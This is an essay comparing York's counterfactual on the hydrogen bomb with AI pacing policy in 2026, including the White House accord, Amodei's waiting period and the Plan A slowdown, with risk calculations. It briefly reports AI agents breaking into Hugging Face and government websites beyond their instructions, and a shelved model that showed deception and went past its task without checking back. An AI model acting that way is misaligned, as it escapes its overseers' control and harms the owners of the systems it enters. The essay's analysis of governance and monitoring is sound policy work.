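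Some of the opposition to the hydrogen bomb disappeared once it looked feasible, even though the weapon was no less destructive than before. In March 1951, Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out how a small fission explosion could set off a fusion explosion of almost any size. Oppenheimer later testified that the new design was so "technically sweet" that one could not argue about it.

| Date | Country | Test | Yield | Type |
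|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | First superbomb, over 50 tons and not a practical weapon |
| November 1952 | United States | King | 0.5 megatons | Fission only |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | Joe 4 | 0.4 megatons | Partly fusion, in a design that could not reach megatons |
| March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | Superbomb that aircraft could carry |
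| November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | 1.6 megatons | First Soviet superbomb |

Bravo's yield was much larger than its designers expected, and the test caused one of the worst radiation accidents in American nuclear testing.

### York's alternative histories

York asked what would have happened if the United States had followed the committee's advice. In both of his alternatives, the United States gives up the Super in 1950 but keeps improving its atomic bombs, so it still has King by November 1952. The Soviet Union ignores this restraint and tests Joe 4 in August 1953. The United States detects the test, realises that it was partly a fusion explosion, and starts its own crash programme.

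The actual programme took about 33 months from Truman's decision to Mike. The same interval, counted from Joe 4, would have ended in the spring of 1956. York thought the United States might have succeeded as early as September 1955, because by 1953 it would have had results from a boosting test and much better computers.

York's two alternatives differ only in the date of the Soviet superbomb. He thought American restraint would most probably have delayed it by some years, because the Mike test had shown Soviet scientists that a much larger explosion was possible, and its fallout may have given them clues to the design. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet superbomb arrives on the same date as it actually did. His article once gives that date as August 1955, apparently a slip for November.

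| | Actual world | Most probable alternative | Worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American superbomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet superbomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |
| Who is first | United States, by 3 years | United States, by roughly 1 to 3 years | United States by 2 months, or Soviet Union by 5 |

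York argued that a few months either way would not have mattered, because a country usually needs several years after a successful test to build a large stock of weapons. According to Wellerstein, the United States had 3,057 atomic bombs in 1955 and the Soviet Union had 200. King would also have narrowed the difference in destructive power. The committee's figures imply that the area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its yield, so the Soviet bomb of 1955 would have destroyed only about 2.2 times the area that King would.

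Even in the worst case, restraint would have kept the world free of superbombs for almost three more years. Stalin died in March 1953, and York thought that Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than their predecessors, might have reached an agreement. He thought an agreement was much less likely than not, but considered the benefit large enough to justify a small risk.

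### What later evidence supports and corrects

Later Soviet evidence supports York's assumption that the Soviet Union would have gone ahead. Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Documents published since the 1990s show that work on the Joe 4 design began in 1948. But the Soviet government ordered full development of the bomb in February 1950, about four weeks after Truman announced the American programme. Without that announcement, Joe 4 might have come later than York assumed.

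York's point about fallout is weaker. Soviet scientists later said they had bungled their analysis of the fallout from the Mike test, though Wellerstein is not sure they were telling the truth. Sakharov dated the decisive idea to the spring of 1954, when the United States was testing Bravo and similar bombs. How the Soviet scientists found it is still disputed. One book suggests a spy at Los Alamos passed on the design, but Wellerstein read the FBI file on the man later named as the suspect and found nothing in it. If the Soviet scientists needed no help from Mike, York's worst case becomes more likely and his most probable case less likely.

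Wellerstein also questions the American dates. Teller and Ulam found their design while working on calculations for a 1951 fusion experiment, which the United States had planned in response to the first Soviet atomic bomb. They might not have found it as quickly without that work. If they had taken a year longer in the alternative world, the first American superbomb could have come as late as April 1957, 17 months after the Soviet one. York's worst case combines a fast Soviet programme with an American one at least as fast as the real one, so it is not quite the worst plausible case.

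With a 17-month gap, Wellerstein's conclusion that the United States would have been safe depends on its atomic bombs being enough to deter an attack. He thinks they would have been, even if only the Soviet Union had superbombs.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that promise with plans for the company and separate recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer commits to following the recommendations if other developers do not.

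Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

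When it announced the policy, Anthropic (2026) also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, safeguards that no company could achieve alone, and unclear evidence of danger. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. Fast progress can therefore weaken the case for caution by making the evidence out of date.

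The February policy still included some conditional promises. If Anthropic had a significant lead, it would delay a highly capable model until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained. It would also delay if all its close competitors could make such an argument and it could not yet match their precautions. The first promise requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, which is hard to get when companies are weeks apart and keep their newest models private. The second resembles conditional caution in the model by Han and his co-authors, but it applies only if every close competitor is careful.

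According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. The policy change is good evidence that competition can weaken a promise to pause. It is weaker evidence of racing, because Anthropic also promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, and changing a policy does not show that the company developed its models any faster.

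### OpenAI's delays

In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI similarly reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly.

In 2026, however, OpenAI slowed down several times. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its Astra model, meaning that the model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Later that month the company described a training pause, reporting great cost and delays to its research. It estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much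 computing power as the work being monitored.

The delay to Astra was short. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, with the slogan "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI described it as better than Anthropic's most advanced models (Semafor, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). The company released two more models later that month, a pace that Gangwar calls "breakneck" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026).

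In the same week as those two releases, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the company had just disclosed cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions, including entering government websites without permission. On 28 September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, attributes the decision to the model's high level of deception and its willingness to go beyond its task without checking back.

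On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

The training pause is better evidence of pacing than the cancelled release. Shelving a finished model is a sacrifice, and a company that cared only about speed would probably have released it. But OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, which limited the loss, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company can also still use a model internally while withholding it from customers.

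### Why the cases do not isolate one cause

Anthropic dropped its promise in February, while OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that a near finish neither always makes developers cautious nor always makes them race. Anthropic also stood to lose more from caution, because it was deciding whether to promise a pause of unknown length while its rivals continued, whereas OpenAI was withholding one model with known faults and had another to sell.

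Several things changed at once in OpenAI's case. Its models were becoming more capable, its agents had broken into another company, and it had income and a reputation to protect. TechSpot notes that the August slowdown came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action against companies that refused to slow down. The September decision came after Sam Altman had joined other company heads in calling for a slower pace, and the day before a meeting between AI executives and President Trump.

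The first Astra delay is the best evidence that measured danger made a developer more cautious, because OpenAI had written the rule before it saw the test result. Nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have followed the rule as strictly without the break-in and the political pressure. The causes are also hard to separate in the case of the atomic bomb, because Germany dropped out just as success was coming closer, while the war with Japan gave the project another purpose.

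Comparing more companies would help separate the effect of test results from the effect of nearness. If test results cause caution, companies with worrying results should slow down more than equally advanced companies with reassuring ones. If nearness is the cause, all of them should change their behaviour at about the same time. The comparison would still be biased, because companies announce their restraint and have reasons to hide safety shortcuts. An experiment such as the July 2026 race game avoids this problem, but its players were competing for only £2.

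### Rules for a historical counterfactual

York's method is useful for other counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened if Roosevelt had stopped work on the atomic bomb in December 1944.

A counterfactual should start with a decision somebody could realistically have made and change as little else as possible. York's counterfactual cancels one programme and leaves the rest of the American arsenal alone. For 1944, the smallest change would be to stop designing and building the bomb at Los Alamos but keep the uranium and plutonium factories running. Closing the factories too would be a different counterfactual and would make a later restart much slower.

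A comparison should also judge decisions by what people knew when they made them. The General Advisory Committee was not certain that the Soviet Union would have a superbomb within ten years, and the Soviets had one after six. A historian can use the real date to work out the consequences of the committee's advice, but not to call the advice careless. Similarly, nobody in December 1944 knew that the plutonium bomb would work or that Japan would surrender the following August.

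A counterfactual should include the worst plausible case as well as the most likely one. If Roosevelt had stopped work on the bomb, in the worst case the American invasion of Japan planned for November 1945 might have gone ahead, with very heavy losses. The likely harm from stopping is much less certain, because historians still disagree about how much the bomb contributed to Japan's surrender. The comparison should also include the possible benefits of stopping. Stalin ordered an all-out Soviet programme two weeks after Hiroshima, and he might have waited longer if the bomb had not been used. However, his spies had already told him about the American project, so the worst case should assume that he would not have waited at all.

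## A worked comparison of three paths for AI

York's rules also apply to a decision that nobody has made yet. From December 2026, AI companies could race without restraint, race while auditors check their safety measures, or slow down under an agreement in which the United States and China inspect each other's data centres. All three paths start with the same companies, chips and laws.

The AI Futures Project expects an unrestrained race to produce superintelligence in 2030. It puts the risk of catastrophe at about 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent if developers had to make a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) before continuing. We use both figures as a common starting point, but they are judgements by forecasters who favour a slowdown, and other informed people would choose much lower ones.

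### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of checks that companies should set up.

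1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

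The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards. The accord allows for later laws but creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told the companies to police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the accord as proof that companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start".

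Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still decide how much oversight they get. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the question is fair because an auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient.

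Internal checks can also fail because managers ignore them. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The best argument for the fourth layer is that a board committee that heard such warnings directly might have acted on them.

The accord sets no speed limit, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race, and a company could still gain by skimping on the checks. If monitoring takes 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers, as OpenAI estimated, a laboratory that moved that power into research would finish takeoff in 17 months instead of 18.

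The risk on this path depends on whether voluntary audits work as well as compulsory safety cases. Suppose there is a one in four chance that they do, and that otherwise they achieve nothing. The risk is then

0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 75 = 66 percent

### Amodei's speed limit

Some people in the industry want to go further than audits. In July 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. As Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *How to pace the US frontier*, the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. It did not set a date for slowing down or a target speed.

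In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down soon. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. The second was that in July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that did not call for it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

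His plan had three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, as supervisors do in some banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter article *AI* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft expressed support within hours, and that Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed.

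The November essay turned the plan into five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. In Parekh's summary, companies would have to:

- assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using it internally
- submit to tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block training as well as release
- admit embedded evaluators
- wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one
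- hold back models whose safety and security had not kept up with their capabilities

Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days as the speed limit. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait for its own models, but it may still use a new model for safety and security work during that time. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could drop them, as it dropped its earlier promise to pause.

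Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states such as China might then build powerful AI first. He wants to negotiate with China on safety while keeping export controls.

The waiting period would probably have a modest effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests it in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. If the pattern continues, a 90-day wait would delay superintelligence by about six months.

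Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two". But 126 days fits within the American lead over China, which he puts at no more than 6 to 12 months. A six-month delay might use up that entire lead.

Inspectors could check compliance with such a rule without judging how dangerous a model is. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a scheme in which a company sends an auditor a hash, a short code computed from the exact contents of a model. The company may then use that version only for safety tests until the waiting period ends. Training can continue meanwhile. A rule that also stopped training would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing, and improvements in algorithms would accumulate.

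### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a much longer slowdown. In the late 2020s, the US government concludes that AI is getting out of control and proposes joint rules to China. China accepts because it has similar fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The scenario optimistically assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, but it tries to have other countries behave realistically and cheat when it benefits them.

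*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the two countries could enforce a deal without trusting each other.

1. They control new chips. A handful of companies design and make AI chips, all of them in the United States, in China or in places under their influence. Both governments order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to check.
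2. They find existing chips. The largest data centres are too big to hide, and sales records lead to most of the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5 percent of all chips.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors monitor what the other is doing. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready.

From the early 2030s, the two countries raise a ceiling on AI capability together, at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of the most brilliant humans. AIs at this level work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres, while people and other AIs monitor them. Superintelligence arrives in 2040.

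The plan also warns against going too slowly. Agreements can collapse, as the Iran nuclear deal did after about two years. A country might train a dangerous AI on the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors missed, though the AI Futures Project thinks this would take more than a decade. Small unmonitored clusters would also eventually be enough to train one.

The AI Futures Project's two risk estimates do not cover this path, so the calculation uses three invented assumptions. Safety research lowers the hazard of the transition by 20 percent of its current value each year. Other catastrophes add a hazard of 0.5 percent a year. The agreement has a 70 percent chance of lasting ten years. If it fails, the risk returns to 75 percent, as if researchers had learned nothing.

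A 75 percent risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. If the agreement lasts, the total is

1.386 × 0.8^10 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.199

which is a risk of 18 percent. Allowing for failure, the risk on this path is

0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 75 = 35 percent

A longer agreement gives researchers more time but is more likely to break down. With the same yearly chance of failure, a slowdown of either 5 or 20 years would carry a risk of 44 percent. The best length is 10 or 11 years, close to the length in the plan, although different assumptions would give a different answer.

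### The three paths side by side

| | Unrestrained race | Voluntary audits | Verified slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Nothing, and superintelligence arrives in 2030 | Auditors and boards check safety controls, but the date stays the same | The United States and China control chips and raise a shared ceiling until 2040 |
| Total risk | 75% | 66%, or 40% if audits work as well as safety cases | 35%, or 18% if the agreement lasts |
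| Gain from breaking ranks | None, because everyone is already racing | About a month's head start for a company that drops monitoring | Possibly decisive, but only after years of secret work on few chips |
| Stored-up computing power | Little, because companies use new chips at once | Little | Large if the agreement fails while the ceiling is far below what the chips allow |
| Order of technologies | Superintelligence comes before most defences | The same, with somewhat better monitoring | Alignment methods and inspection tools come first |
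| Cost of waiting | None | Almost none | About 620 million deaths in ten years, some of which earlier AI might have prevented |
| What outsiders could verify | Only what companies choose to publish | Whether controls work, if auditors are independent and have enough access | Where most chips are and what they are doing, but not every new algorithm |

The risk estimates in the table depend on the assumptions behind them. The comparison also leaves out any reduction in risk from audits under the slowdown, although Plan A includes inspections at least as strict as the accord's. But the slowdown requires two rival governments to agree, while the audits require only promises that companies have already made.

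As a compromise, the Institute for Progress proposes slowing down only if AI passes stated thresholds. If the danger turns out to be small, this avoids a needless ten-year delay. If the danger is as large as the AI Futures Project believes, and the tests for those thresholds miss it one time in five, the risk is 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 75, or 43 percent. That is 8 points more than if the slowdown had started regardless of the tests.

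The threshold would also have to be crossed early enough to leave time to act. If monitoring equipment takes two years to develop and a test gives six months' warning, the slowdown comes too late. A conditional plan therefore needs governments to build the tools in advance, much as requested in the July letter.

### Objections and replies

**Losing the lead to China.** A slowdown that binds only American companies gives Chinese ones time to catch up. Lifland and colleagues reply that it would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. That is probably true of companies that copy, but it is not true of a country that makes its own discoveries. A joint agreement avoids the problem by binding both sides, but it gives up the American lead.

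**Protecting established companies.** Rules that large companies help to write may suit them better than their smaller competitors. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that smaller laboratories were unhappy about a voluntary framework that the government had discussed with the industry's major players and kept private. The cost of complying with rules can also favour large companies. A 20 million dollar audit is trivial for a company with sales of 50 billion dollars, but it takes a fifth of the revenue of a company with sales of 100 million.

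Amodei's proposal partly addresses this by exempting companies far from the frontier. A small company would bear the full cost only once it caught up, but that is when it would start competing with the leaders. In Gan's model, two racing laboratories are less dangerous than five, so shutting out newcomers could make the race safer, though it would also concentrate power.

Some suspect that Anthropic's restraint is good for its business. According to Parekh, its share price rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the November essay, so investors did not seem to expect heavy losses from the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and a policy can be sensible even if it benefits the company proposing it.

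**Doubts about verification.** Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained in mid-November that nobody knew what pacing would involve, which let opponents attack ideas that its supporters did not hold. Amodei's waiting period, published twelve days later, is at least specific. It would be fairly easy to check inside a company that admits evaluators, but much harder in a secret government project.

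The hidden chips in Plan A are a more serious difficulty. A country that kept 1.5 percent of its chips secret would need algorithms 67 times as efficient to do what all its chips could do before. That would take less than four years if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, and more than ten if they improved 1.5-fold a year. The hidden project would then still have to develop superintelligence, so these are not estimates of when it would succeed. They suggest that the agreement must slow research on algorithms as well as control chips.

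Plan A includes attempts to slow that research. Some critics want to go further and restrict what researchers may publish or teach. Such restrictions might delay a dangerous discovery, but they would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI is safe.

Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that careful development will turn out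 well.

### Where things stood in December 2026

In early December 2026, the world was on the second path. The accord was in force, but only as a promise, and no federal law limited the speed of AI development. Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders supported a bill on AI, but Stanton (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House might respond coldly. The US government had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would be useful but falls far short of inspecting data centres.

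Time is short for a verified slowdown if the AI Futures Project is right about 2030. If developing the monitoring technology took two years from January 2027, it would be ready in January 2029. That would leave between one and two years to negotiate, move the chips and train inspectors. There would be more time if some of this happened in parallel or if a shorter domestic slowdown came first.

### Changing one assumption at a time

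Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the others as before.

| Change | Race | Audits | Slowdown | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 66% | 35% | Slowdown |
| Safety research lowers the hazard by 10% a year | 75% | 66% | 51% | Slowdown |
| Safety research achieves nothing | 75% | 66% | 76% | Audits |
| Audits always work as well as safety cases | 75% | 40% | 35% | Slowdown |
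| The agreement has a 40% chance of lasting | 75% | 66% | 52% | Slowdown |
| The agreement has a 10% chance of lasting | 75% | 66% | 69% | Audits |
| A failed agreement leads to a 90% risk | 75% | 66% | 40% | Slowdown |
| Other catastrophes add 2% a year | 75% | 66% | 43% | Slowdown |
| The race carries a 5% risk | 5% | 4% | 5% | Audits |

In the last row, audits that work reduce the hazard by the same proportion as before. The slowdown is slightly more dangerous than the race in this row, because ten more years of exposure to other catastrophes add more risk than safety research can remove. Audits are the safest of the three paths whenever the race carries a risk below about 7 percent. Much of the disagreement about slowing down may therefore come from different starting estimates of the race's risk, before anyone considers treaties or inspectors.

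**Safety learning.** The slowdown is safer than the audits if safety research lowers the hazard by more than about 4 percent a year. If the audits were certain to work as well as safety cases, that threshold would rise to 16 percent. Good audits are therefore the strongest alternative to a long slowdown, but the accord's weakness is that nothing ensures the audits will be good.

A longer American lead changes the figures only if a domestic law makes American companies slow down together. If they spent a seven-month lead on safety, the risk would fall from 75 to 70 percent. They would need a lead of about five and a half years to match the 35 percent risk under the international slowdown.

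The comparison would change if researchers learned fast enough to halve the hazard every year. A two-year domestic slowdown would then bring the risk down to 30 percent, and the ten-year agreement would bring it down to 26 percent. Amodei's hopes for an extra year or two would be reasonable in that case, though the United States would still need a longer lead than it has. His disagreement with Lifland is largely about how quickly researchers can learn.

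The lead also matters to people who think a future shared with China would be worse than one led by the United States. If the United States were certain to win a race, the ranking would change only for someone who thinks the shared future is worth less than about 46 percent as much as a US-led one, because the slowdown makes a good future much more likely.

**Verification.** The slowdown remains safer than the audits if the agreement has more than a 15 percent chance of lasting. That threshold is low because a failed agreement is assumed to be no worse than the race. It could well be worse, since a cheating government might be less careful than today's companies and the race could restart with a large stock of unused chips. If failure meant a 90 percent risk, the agreement would need a 33 percent chance of lasting. If the audits also worked as well as safety cases, the agreement would need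 an almost 70 percent chance, and which path is safest could then depend on the quality of inspections.

For humanity as a whole, the audits would be safer than the slowdown only if other catastrophes added more than about 8 percent risk for each year of delay. For people now alive, the safer path depends on age. The table shows each person's chance of living to see a good outcome, assuming, as Bostrom does, a constant yearly chance of dying.

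| Person | Race | Audits | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years left | 25% | 34% | 52% |
| 10 years left | 25% | 34% | 29% |

Someone with less than about 13 years left to live does better with the audits. But *Introducing Plan A* puts cures for cancer in 2035, five years before superintelligence, because AIs as capable as the best human scientists would already be at work. If medicine from those AIs kept people alive from then on, a person with 10 years left would have a 42 percent chance under the slowdown, which would again be the best of the three paths.
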